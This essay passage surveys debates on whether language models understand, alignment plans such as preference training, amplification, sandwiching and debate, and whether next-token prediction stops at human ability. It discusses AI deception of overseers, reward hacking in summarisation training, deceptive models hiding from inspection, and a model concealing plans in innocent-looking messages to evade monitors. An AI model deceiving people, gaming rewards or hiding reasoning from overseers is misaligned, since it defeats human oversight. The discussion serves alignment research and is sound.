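| Main risks | Future systems with aims or abilities that people cannot control | Bias, environmental cost and misplaced trust today |

The third row shows the sharpest contrast. Gurkenglas had wanted to use a model that could pass a Turing test in place of a safety researcher. Bender and colleagues called work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development" and asked for the harms of mimicking people to be studied before anyone went further. If they are right about how the models work, Gurkenglas's HCH proposal also fails.

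The two lists of risks depend less on this dispute than people on either side often assume. A model with an accurate picture of the world can still be prejudiced, expensive and too readily believed, so refuting the parrot description would leave most of the objections in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" unanswered. But the description affects how seriously people take the alignment researchers' fears, since a machine that only stitches phrases together is unlikely to scheme.

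### A model that learned a board from lists of moves

In 2020 the critics had experimental evidence. BERT had done surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, but its score fell to chance when other researchers added examples so that words such as "not" no longer hinted at the right answer. This showed that one model used surface cues on one test, which doesn't rule out that learning to predict text could produce something deeper.

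In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues used the board game Othello to test whether a language model can learn more than the surface of its training data. Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The team trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data recorded each game only as a list of squares, such as C4 or D3, without the rules or any description of the board.

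Othello-GPT's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

They then examined the model with a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some fact from the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. Here the fact was whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, while a similar probe on an untrained network was wrong on about 26%.

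A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested whether changing that information changed the model's predictions. They adjusted the model's internal numbers until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Each missing or wrongly included move counted as an error. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 when the researchers left the numbers alone. The method also worked for positions that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. The model could not have copied its answers for those positions from any game in its training data.

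Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model represented the board more simply than Li's team had thought. It recorded each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A much simpler probe that used this scheme was right on up to 99.6% of squares. Late in the game, the model often computed the legal moves before it had computed the full board. Nanda and colleagues suspected that it had also learned shortcuts for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal anyway.

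These results refute the general claim that a system trained only on sequences of symbols cannot form a model of what produced them. A defender of the critique can still say that Othello is an unusually easy case, because a short program can work out the position of every disc from the list of moves, while a paragraph about a quarrel leaves out most of what happened. The defender can also say that the model's board has no connection to physical discs on a table, since its squares count as "black" or "white" only because the researchers who trained the probe supplied those labels.

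### Newer tests

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. With the full set of artificial games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates were roughly 3% to 6% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard also matched up the models' internal representations without telling the matching program which ones corresponded, and reported accuracy of up to 99%. They present this as a counterexample to Bender and Koller. It is good evidence that different networks learn similar representations of the board, but it doesn't settle the question of reference, because it only compares models that were all trained on lists of moves.

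Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found a very different result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a model on simulated orbits, and it accurately predicted the paths of planets in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further, on a small set of examples, to output the gravitational force on a planet. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed few examples, but this one produced a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law differed between samples of the data. When the models they tested on Othello were given new tasks, they tended to generalize based on which moves were legal next rather than on the whole board.

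The orbit model's result is compatible with the Othello-GPT results, though the two seem to conflict at first. A network can represent the board in a usable form and still rely mostly on whatever helps it predict the next token, because training rewards only that. For the critics, the orbit result is the best recent evidence that a model can predict accurately while relying on a patchwork of rules of thumb. It does not show that language models rely entirely on such rules, because the orbit model was not trained on text.

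In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave language models plain-English descriptions of invented languages, with no example sentences. The languages' rules went against common patterns in real text, so a system that only followed familiar word patterns should tend towards wrong answers. The team collected 50 responses per rule from each of five setups, including GPT-4o and a Llama base model. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most models followed most rules, though the base model's responses shifted less. Some answers to hard translation tasks matched the answer key exactly. The preprint covers only part of a larger set of rules, and its evidence comes only from the models' outputs. Zimmerman and colleagues claim that some abstraction exists, and explicitly do not claim human-like understanding.

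It is uncertain how far the laboratory findings extend to large chatbots. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that many findings about the insides of language models do not carry over to other settings, and that researchers often claim more about causes than their evidence supports. The second criticism does not apply to Li and colleagues, because they intervened on their model, but they left open whether their result extends to models trained on ordinary language.

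### The argument since ChatGPT

Scott Alexander replied for the alignment side in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He thinks the critics confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but people don't think about reproduction when they do arithmetic. He also returns to the predictive theory of the brain, which he had once applied to GPT-2. On that theory, a child learns to add partly because adding correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Similarly, a model trained on prediction can learn ordinary procedures for arithmetic or gain knowledge about tigers.

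Alexander takes an example from Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. By his account, Claude represents quantities such as the position in the line as points along spirals in six dimensions, and compares them by rotating the spirals. The task is next-token prediction, but Claude does it by calculation rather than by looking up which token tends to follow which.

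Alexander is right that being trained to predict does not mean a model does nothing but predict, but only experiments can show which models have learned which procedures. His comparison with the brain also passes over the difference that matters most to Bender and Koller, which is that a child senses a world it can touch and people who respond. Alexander mentions the difference between tokens and sense data as one of the critics' other arguments, but leaves it for later.

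*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that language models learn correlations from a fixed body of text, whereas a system that takes actions as input can learn what its actions cause. A language model "can only predict the next word in a description of a fire", it argues, while the other system could simulate the heat and the collapse of the building. This contrast is too strong, because a good enough description of a fire has to include the collapse at the right moment, and the paper itself concedes that a system trained only on passive observation may also learn false causes. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) says the dispute is still central to language research. It cites models that represent game boards and geographical coordinates, and others that fail to keep track of a changing situation or to reason through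 several causal steps.

The claim that language models lack "any model of the world" has held up worst, since even small networks trained on sequences can learn one. The claim about reference still holds for a model trained only on text if meaning requires a link to things outside language, though that depends partly on how meaning is defined. The warning about fluent text does not depend on either claim. Zimmerman and colleagues, who set out to refute the parrot hypothesis, agree that a plausible answer does not reveal how a model produced it. A reader still cannot tell from a single confident paragraph whether the language model that wrote it has a working model of the subject.

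## Which alignment plans were rebuilt around language models?

From 2019, while the dispute about meaning continued, alignment researchers experimented on GPT-2 and GPT-3. They also adapted for language models older plans that Paul Christiano and others had drawn up for hypothetical systems. The plans differ in how much they require of the people who supervise the model. The simplest needs a person who can recognise a good answer, and the most ambitious are meant to work even when nobody can.

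### Prosaic alignment

In 2016 Christiano considered the possibility that engineers could build a machine as capable as a person without a new theory of intelligence, using existing learning methods and far more computing power. He called such a machine prosaic AGI (artificial general intelligence), and prosaic alignment is the work of making it act as people intend. He put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%. He also thought researchers could start work on alignment at once, because the details they would learn from the finished machine would change the problem very little.

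Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought aligning such a machine was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that nobody could be confident of this, because it is a claim about every method anyone might ever think of. He added that if they were right, people should find out early, because safety would then depend on agreements between developers.

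His own example was a reinforcement-learning system that runs a company for maximum profit. He expected reinforcement learning because he thought other methods would need new ideas to get beyond human performance. GPT-3 had no reward to maximise, but it was general, it came from existing methods, and it had improved mainly by getting bigger. Researchers who had been testing their ideas in small artificial games could now ask a model for a summary or for advice, and nobody can write a rule for scoring advice that is as simple as the one for winning at Go.

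### A model that could help but doesn't

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a much-discussed example in 2021. GPT-3 had trained on a lot of writing about symptoms and remedies, and its answers to some prompts suggested that it could give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But when asked an ordinary question, it tended to write what a random internet user might write next. As with GPT-2's homework essay on the Civil War, a poor answer did not show that the model lacked the knowledge.

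If GPT-3 already has the medical knowledge, developers might need only a few thousand examples to get the model to use it. If it doesn't, those examples will mostly teach it to sound like a doctor.

In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind described the problem as misspecification, a gap between what designers intend and what they specify. Designers want an accurate and useful writer, but they specify it with web text full of errors and prejudice. Filters like the one Brown's team used for GPT-3 remove only some of these. Kenton's group also expected trouble once model-written text spread across the web and entered later training data, because models would then grow more confident in whatever they already tended to write.

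How far extra training can go depends on what the supervisors can do. Instruction tuning needs someone who can demonstrate the task. Preference training needs only someone who can tell a good result from a bad one, as a reader can judge a novel without being able to write one. When people can't judge the results either, they need help, and researchers call methods for providing that help scalable oversight.

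### Learning from people's choices

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted to show that a language model could learn a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. They gave the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the opening of a book passage and had it write four continuations. Paid labelers picked the most cheerful one or, in a separate run, the most vividly descriptive.

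To turn these choices into a training signal, the researchers gave each continuation a score $r$ and assumed that a labeler picks continuation $b$ with probability

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}$$

If the scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, the labeler should pick the first continuation 61% of the time. The reward model started as a copy of the language model, and the researchers trained it to give scores that made the labelers' choices as probable as possible. They then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to write high-scoring text, with a penalty for moving too far from its original probabilities. After training on 5,000 choices, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to plain GPT-2's 88% of the time when judging cheerfulness and 86% when judging descriptiveness.

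Summarisation was harder. The team collected 60,000 labels for summarising Reddit posts and another 60,000 for news articles, then had labelers compare the trained model's summaries with three alternatives.

| The trained model's summary against | Reddit posts: wins | News articles: wins |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2's summary | 96% | 91% |
| A summary written by a person | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

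Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarisation model that mostly learned to copy. Its summaries beat human-written ones 96% of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the source text. The model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Copying made the summaries more accurate, and the researchers found no unsupported statements in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries, compared with 6 of 30 from plain GPT-2. The researchers told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but gave no instructions about copying, and labelers could work fast by mainly checking for copied sentences. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with the researchers only 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues called this a mismatch between the quality they wanted and the quality the labelers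 measured.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried again in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, with larger models and much closer supervision of the labelers, whose agreement with the researchers rose to 77% on choices between two summaries. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on such choices to the original Reddit posters' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries. This was much better evidence that training on people's choices could make a model better than the people it had imitated. The team also found that when reinforcement learning drove the reward model's scores very high, people liked the summaries less, because the model had found text that scored well without being good.

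### Copying a person who has help

Preference training stops working when labelers can no longer tell good answers from bad. Imitative amplification, one of the schemes compared in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), is meant to work beyond that point using only imitation. Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, finished the overview the week the GPT-3 paper appeared.

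A person answers a question with access to a model $M$, which they can ask about parts of it. Hubinger writes this combination as $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$. Developers then train the model to imitate the combination, which gives a better model, and the person answers new questions with the help of that one:

$$M_{n+1} \approx \mathrm{Amp}(M_n)$$

If $M_0$ imitates one unaided person and people always ask three sub-questions, the next model imitates a group of 4 people, and the models after that imitate groups of 13, 40 and 121. With unlimited data, model size and training time, the process would produce HCH, the endless tree of humans consulting humans that Gurkenglas had wanted to build from GPT-2.

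If each of the 121 answers has an independent 1% chance of being wrong and nobody catches the mistakes, the chance that all of them are right is about 30%. The scheme therefore relies on the people in the tree to check the answers they receive.

Hubinger judged every proposal by four tests, including outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that people would be happy with a model that really pursued its training objective. The scheme does well on this test because its objective is to copy people whom the developers choose and instruct. Inner alignment means that training actually produces a model that pursues the objective, and copying a good example does not guarantee that. Hubinger proposed that the person and the previous model inspect each new model for deception, although he thought that a model that was already deceptive might hide it. He suggested that inspectors might instead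 look for a simpler property that rules out deception, namely that the model picks its output for its closeness to HCH and not for its effects on the world.

His other two tests concern competitiveness, since a safe method doesn't help if nobody can afford to use it. He thought imitating human language would be an efficient way to train a model for tasks like decision-making, though not for fine motor control. Whether the final system would be capable enough depends on whether people can always split a hard problem into easier ones. If some discoveries require insights that can't be reached by answering smaller questions, the scheme will miss them.

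The closest large test was *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), by Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI. They used human demonstrations and preferences to train GPT-3 models to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. Labellers could judge each step without reading the book. People who had read the books gave the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, about the score of a typical human summary, 5% of the time. Splitting the task produced usable training signals, but the model still summarised books much worse than an ordinary reader.

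### A guide that people can read

Christiano's next plan, from July 2020, addressed a different weakness of neural networks. A network trained on one set of cases may generalise wrongly to another. Christiano called the plan "learning the prior". Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, called it imitative generalisation and explained it with dog photographs. If every husky in the training photos stands on snow, a network may learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky", and it will then fail on a husky in a field. A person would find that rule absurd, and the plan uses this judgement.

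The developers search for a written guide $z$, such as a set of instructions for recognising breeds. They choose the guide with the highest value of

$$\log \mathrm{Prior}(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P(y \mid x, z)$$

The first term is how plausible a person finds the guide before seeing any photos. The second is the sum, over the labeled photos $D$, of how probable the person would consider the correct label $y$ for photo $x$ if the guide were true. Two models learn to predict these judgements, so nobody has to ask a person millions of times.

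Suppose a person assigns a prior of one in a hundred to a guide that describes huskies as large, fluffy and wolf-like, and one in a million to the white-pixel guide. If both fit the photos equally well, the sensible guide scores 9.2 nats higher. Enough data can outweigh the difference in priors, though. If the white-pixel guide gave each correct label a probability of 90% and the sensible one gave it 80%, the white-pixel guide would gain 0.118 nats per photo and take the lead after 79 photos.

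Finally, people label a sample of the new photos using the winning guide, and a model learns to predict their labels on photos of the same kind. The model never has to apply what it learned on snow to grass, because the people do that with the guide. Readers of Christiano's post pointed out that a model that planned to give one disastrous answer in a very large number could still pass through training unnoticed. Christiano agreed that the method protects only the average quality of the answers.

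For hard subjects the guide would be long enough to fill a library. Christiano proposed that another model hold it and that people consult it through amplification or debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges. Barnes, who had run debate experiments with human participants, discussed on Filan's AI safety podcast (2021) how imitative generalisation could strengthen debate. The debaters could cite short passages from the guide, so the judge would not need to read the rest.

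The serious difficulty is that a readable guide may not exist at all. Barnes imagined a blind person labeling photographs from written instructions, who would have to work through each picture pixel by pixel. She suggested attaching notes to the parts of a neural network, so that a person could use its "floppy ear" detector without understanding how it works. But someone could write "husky detector" beside a part that detects snow, and the labels on the training photos would still be right. The plan then depends on people noticing that the notes make no sense. Christiano later said that finding a guide that holds everything a network has learned seemed really hard, and was perhaps only a restatement of the original problem. A later commentary, *notes on learning the prior*, treats the idea as an instructive exercise, not a complete plan.

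### Sandwiching

Cotra wanted researchers to practise on models that were already better than some people at some tasks, instead of waiting for superhuman machines. In her set-up, called sandwiching, the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. For example, experts first train a coding model with their demonstrations and judgements to show how good the model can be. A second team then tries to reach the same result with supervisors who cannot program. This team may use other models, split up the work or have the model generate explanations, but it may not use anything from the experts. If the team succeeds, its method has some chance of working later, when no experts are available.

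She excluded several kinds of project, including making a model larger and working on tasks with a simple score, such as Go. She preferred tasks where people's judgement is the only measure, such as advice, translation and long answers about economics or physics.

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, liked sandwiching but gave 80% odds that nobody would solve it across different subjects without a conceptual advance. He compared it to a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract when only the owner knows what she wants and only the lawyer knows the law. People have had this problem for centuries, yet an owner who also knows the law still usually ends up with a better contract. Rohin Shah answered that an owner with a year to study could catch up, and that amplification is an attempt to provide the equivalent of that year with less effort. Wentworth doubted that many people who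 each think briefly can replace one who thinks for a long time.

His main worry was that any project that relies on human approval alone will produce answers that look good without being good. Kenton's group made this worry precise. They studied language agents, which act only by writing text, because safety research had focused on machines that can act physically and had assumed that a system that only talks could do little harm. They said an AI system deceives a person if the person takes its message to mean something false and responds in a way that benefits the system. The benefit can be a lower loss or a higher reward, and the system need not intend to deceive. Withholding a message can also count as deception.

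The definition separates pretraining from preference training. A base model that repeats a medical myth is making an error, because no reader's response changes its loss. But if a labeler believes the myth and ranks the answer highly, the model is rewarded for it, and further training makes such answers more common. Kenton and colleagues saw the same risk in debate, since a judge may find a simple lie more convincing than a complicated truth, but they thought it was probably better to have systems that can debate than not.

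### What the experiments found

In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans tested the diagnosis directly. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common myth, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. People gave true answers to 94% of the questions. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged accuracy, gave true answers to 58%. Larger models usually did worse. In one family of open models, the version with 6 billion parameters was 17% less truthful than the smallest. The larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions of the same form, so they had not become less capable overall.

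The 58% figure makes GPT-3 look worse than it would on typical questions. The researchers tried their first questions on the model and dropped most of those it got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 that they expected some people and models to get wrong, without trying these on the model. Small models also scored higher because they gave vague answers, which contain no false claim. But vagueness cannot explain why larger models did worse when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to fixed true and false answers. The result follows from the loss, which rewards a model for matching writers even where they are wrong. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions, and that most of the improvement came with post-training.

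In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Anthropic tried a very simple remedy. It prompted a base model with fourteen sample conversations between a person asking questions and a helpful, honest assistant. In one of them, the assistant is asked about an election in Bangladesh, says that its memory is hazy and tells the person to check the details. Given this prompt, the model continues the text as the same sort of assistant.

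The team tested base models of up to 52 billion parameters on pairs of responses to the same request, one good and one bad. Larger models favoured the good response more often even without the conversation prompt, and the prompt helped them more. Small models wrote worse computer code with the prompt, while large ones did not. Since the prompt takes up space that the model could use for other text, the team also trained a new copy to reproduce the prompted model's probabilities, and it did about as well without the prompt. Such a large change in behaviour from so little text supports the view that the base model could already write as a good assistant. However, the test measured which responses the model gave higher probability, which is weaker evidence than long conversations with users.

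Raters preferred the smallest version of InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which was the strongest evidence that size was not the problem. A model with less than a hundredth of the parameters is unlikely to contain more knowledge, so the difference probably comes from how the two models use what they have. Some of GPT-3's disadvantage came from prompting, since raters preferred the full-size InstructGPT 85% of the time, but 71% when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. On *TruthfulQA*, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

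Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model with the preferences of their contractors and OpenAI's customers, and with their own instructions to the contractors, not with human values in general. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on tests of bias, and when a user asked for offensive text, it wrote more offensive text than GPT-3 did. The contractors could judge most of the answers without help, so the experiment did not test the case that amplification and sandwiching address.

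### Safety research or product development?

Cotra expected critics to object that her proposal resembled what a company would do anyway for profit. She replied that a company picks easy tasks, hires the best experts it can and adds tricks that suit one product, whereas sandwiching rules out using the experts and aims for methods that work on any subject. Her defence works well for sandwiching but much less well for InstructGPT, because OpenAI tested InstructGPT on its customers' requests and sold the result.

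Critics also feared that impressive demonstrations would attract money to AI development. Cotra replied that spending on AI was about a hundred times larger than spending on this kind of alignment research, so each dollar of research would have to attract about a hundred dollars of investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as the research. This seemed unlikely in 2021, but ChatGPT, which owed much of its appeal to post-training, later reached an estimated 100 million users in two months and set off a race among technology companies.

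Christiano, who had led much of OpenAI's early work on human feedback, defended that work in 2023. He argued that other developers would soon have found the method, since it is the simplest way to make a language model useful, and that researchers need working versions of simple methods before they can study harder problems. Cotra had estimated that without him a paper like Stiennon's might have come a year or so later. The longer the method would have taken to appear without him, the more his work could have helped safety, but the larger his share of the responsibility for the race. A year's delay in the method would not have delayed GPT-3, though, and nobody knows how much of the later investment depended on the method making chatbots polite.

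### The plans in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, preference training was a standard part of building a chatbot, although AI systems now supply many of the rankings it uses. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to rank possible responses for training.

Sandwiching also survived, mostly under the name of scalable oversight. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic found that people who chatted with an unreliable model answered hard exam and reading questions better than either did alone. Khan and colleagues (2024) had two stronger models debate questions about a text that the weaker judges could not see. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without the debate. These experiments still use questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could score the participants. In 2025 Google DeepMind made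 oversight with AI assistance a main part of its published approach to safety. The same year, the UK's AI Security Institute, where Geoffrey Irving, a co-inventor of debate, is chief scientist, published a sketch of how debate could support a formal argument that a system is safe.

Developers have largely dropped imitative amplification, in the form Hubinger described, from their plans, though work on scalable oversight still splits tasks into pieces that people can check. Imitative generalisation did not become a training method either. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, which soon turned to the underlying problem of getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer.

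## Does learning to predict human text stop at human ability?

*TruthfulQA* suggests that language models learn people's mistakes from the training text, so they might learn people's limits too. Between 2020 and 2023, many people concluded that language models would be human-bounded, meaning unable to exceed the ability of the people who wrote that text. Several alignment researchers replied that next-token prediction has no such limit. They were right about the training objective, but the objective alone does not determine how capable a real model becomes or how much of its ability people see.

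### The case for a ceiling

The argument for a ceiling is strongest when it starts from the loss. A model at the minimum loss has matched the true proportions in human text, so when it samples from its own probabilities it produces every kind of text exactly as often as people do. For any set of texts $A$,

$$Q(A) = P(A)$$

where $P(A)$ is the probability that a text by a person belongs to $A$, and $Q(A)$ is the same probability for a text by the model. Let $A$ be the texts that contain a correct proof of a theorem beyond every living mathematician. People never write such a text, so both probabilities are zero. A model that did write these proofs would have a higher loss, since it would be spending probability on text that does not occur.

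The LessWrong post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* (2022) sets out an argument, which its author had heard in casual conversation, that a future GPT would not exceed human ability. To reach the lowest loss, it seems, the model only has to model the people who wrote its training text. For example, nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it appears in no training text, and not knowing it doesn't raise the model's loss.

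Lukas Finnveden, who had extrapolated GPT-3's test scores to larger models, considered the argument when a reader asked how a bigger GPT could become more intelligent than the people who wrote its training data. He compared GPT to an image classifier trained on labels from people, which can become cheaper and more consistent than people but not vastly better at classifying. Consistency does improve accuracy, because when five people each choose between two labels with 80% accuracy and make independent mistakes, their majority choice is right 94% of the time. A model that learns how often people choose each label and always picks the most common one gets the same kind of benefit, but it still fails wherever most people fail.

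### Why a ceiling would make models safer

If learning to predict human text did stop at human ability, people could supervise a language model roughly as they supervise one another. A clever person could have made any of its plans, so other clever people could check them. The rapid progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would also slow near human level, leaving more time to prepare for stronger systems.

In *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* (2023), Nadav Brandes accepted that language models could in theory exceed human ability, but he expected training on text to push them past it much less strongly than reinforcement learning would. A program that learns chess by predicting the moves in human games ends up weaker than AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning to win. By the same reasoning, learning a fact that no person has ever known and that has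 no bearing on how people think would not help a language model predict human text.

Brandes also thought that developers might not need stronger models. He couldn't think of any mental step that people can do in an instant and GPT-4 can't, so a program that ran GPT-4 many times, feeding each output into the next run, might approach human level on long tasks. The intermediate steps would be in English, so a person or another model could check them for alarming plans and conclusions that don't follow. To hide a plan, the model would have to form it within a single step and then leave itself a message that looked innocent. Brandes saw nothing in pretraining that would teach this, because the loss depends only on how well a model predicts text, not on whether it has this skill.

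This reassurance depended on developers staying with pure language models. Brandes warned that training a model to communicate well with its own later runs would reward goal-directed behaviour, and that rewarding long-term results would be particularly dangerous. A later reviewer judged Brandes somewhat wrong about agency, because people had deliberately built systems around language models that let the models act as agents. The reviewer still thought language models could be a safe basis for AI that does not act on its own.

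Even a firm ceiling at human ability would give less protection than it seems to, because it would limit only the quality of a single answer. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, each working faster than a person. Gurkenglas and Hubinger had relied on this when they proposed combining many imitated people into something more capable than any one researcher, but a group of copies with bad aims would have the same advantage.

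### What people write down without working it out

The LessWrong user replied to the party guest that text contains information about the world, not only about its writers. Suppose the web contains many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any person. A person may have posted the games, but a model that predicts the moves really well has to play at Stockfish's level. Anyone could then use the model as a strong chess engine by typing in the heading of a Stockfish game and the moves so far, and playing whatever move it predicted. The user claimed only that human authorship does not rule this out, not that a GPT would learn it, since a GPT's design may not allow for a good chess engine.

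Commenters added records of share prices and the results sections of scientific papers. Scientists run an experiment because they cannot work out the result beforehand, but a model predicting the paper has to predict that result. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), some models averaged 81.4% on a version of this task, against 63.4% for human experts. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a medical example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Without understanding a new disease, doctors can record that a bat farmer arrived with a cough and later developed a fever. A model that must predict the fever does better if it has learned how the disease develops.

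The equation $Q(A) = P(A)$ still holds in these examples, but it no longer implies a limit at human understanding, because people write down many things they could not have worked out.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the general form of this reply in March 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that next-token prediction might match people but never surpass them. Sutskever answered that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to ...". People act on thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor would have to learn about those too. Much of this argument depends on how well the model must predict. The orbit model that Vafa and colleagues tested predicted the paths of planets accurately without learning Newton's mechanics.

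### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gave another argument against a ceiling at human ability. He supposed that the web contains a list of numbers, each the product of two primes and followed by those primes. Whoever made the list chose the primes first and multiplied them, as in 43 × 47 = 2,021, which a computer can do in an instant even for primes of 300 digits. The model sees the product first and has to find the primes, and at that size no known method for ordinary computers can do so in a reasonable time.

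A text might give the product of two 300-digit primes, followed by the primes themselves. There are about $1.3 \times 10^{297}$ primes of that length, so a model that can only guess among them has an average loss of about 684 nats on the first one. The product determines both primes, so a perfect predictor would have an average loss of at most 0.69 nats, from not knowing which one the writer put first. A model with the minimum possible loss could therefore factor numbers that no human can.

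If that model wrote a whole list from scratch, the list would look ordinary, because anyone with a computer could have written it. Its superhuman ability would appear only when someone typed in a product without knowing its factors and let the model continue. The argument for a ceiling applies to texts that a model writes from scratch, but people mostly use models to continue texts they have begun.

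Yudkowsky gave a similar example with hashes, which are codes that a computer can easily calculate from a text but cannot practically turn back into the text. One commenter had heard skilled Google engineers say that even huge networks must stop at human level because the internet is at human level. The engineers changed their minds when they heard the hash example.

His other examples concern everyday writing. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting a person's next mistake requires knowing that person well. Yudkowsky compared the predictor to an actress, who can reproduce her character's errors without being as error-prone herself. Writers also spend hours on passages that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Someone making up nonsense words can write anything, but giving the correct next word a 20% chance would require extraordinary knowledge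 of the writer.

Yudkowsky admitted that GPT-4 was still less intelligent than people in many ways. But he called it "naked mathematical truth" that GPT-4's training task is harder than being a human, and he thought it would be surprising if such training produced a system that thinks like a human.

### Does a harder task produce a stronger mind?

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that next-token prediction doesn't stop at human level, but that the comparison with being human was wrong. On the theory of the brain that Scott Alexander had applied to GPT-2, people also learn by predicting, and their task has no upper limit either. Kulveit's example was a friend who had analysed the data that led to the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. To predict what the detectors would show, the friend's brain needed a model of vast numbers of particle collisions.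 He argued that, with unlimited resources, predicting text and predicting sensory input both amount to understanding everything in the observable universe that anyone could understand.

The difficulty of a task is therefore weak evidence about the mind that attempts it. Kulveit gave the example that offering someone a million dollars to prove a famous unproved conjecture within five minutes would not make them any smarter. In his view, people and GPTs differ in the data they predict, how they process it and how much computation they can do. He found it alarming that GPTs, unlike human brains, multiply in size every few months.

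He also disputed the point about errors, arguing that some of a person's errors are systematic and that the simplest way to predict these is often to copy the thinking that led to them. Others are random, like lottery numbers, so a system with limited resources would spend little effort trying to predict them. If Kulveit is right, a real predictor could think like a person in some respects and very unlike one in others.

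Paul Christiano, who expected GPTs to become much smarter than people in the limit, made a related point with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Yet a program that wins a third of its games is doing no better than chance.

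A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* noted that Yudkowsky had retreated in the comments to the claim that human ability is not enough to solve a GPT's task. That claim is true, and it refutes the idea that learning to predict human text must stop at human ability. But it does not show that GPTs will think differently from people. As the reviewer pointed out, that conclusion requires the training task to differ from the one people face, and whether the task is harder hardly matters.

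### What a finite model learns

A real model has a limited number of parameters, a limited amount of text and a fixed amount of computation for each token. Training uses these where they lower the average loss most. If a line with 300-digit primes came up once in every 10 billion tokens, perfect factoring would lower the average loss by less than a ten-millionth of a nat. Training also works by small adjustments, and a partly learned factoring method would not improve the model's predictions.

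The pretraining loss weights every token equally, but people care about only a few. In the sentence "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of Kenya", a reader cares whether the model can predict "Kenya", but the loss gives "rainy" the same weight. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* reports that fairly small models can beat people at next-token prediction. The equal weighting may partly explain why these models still do worse than people at answering questions.

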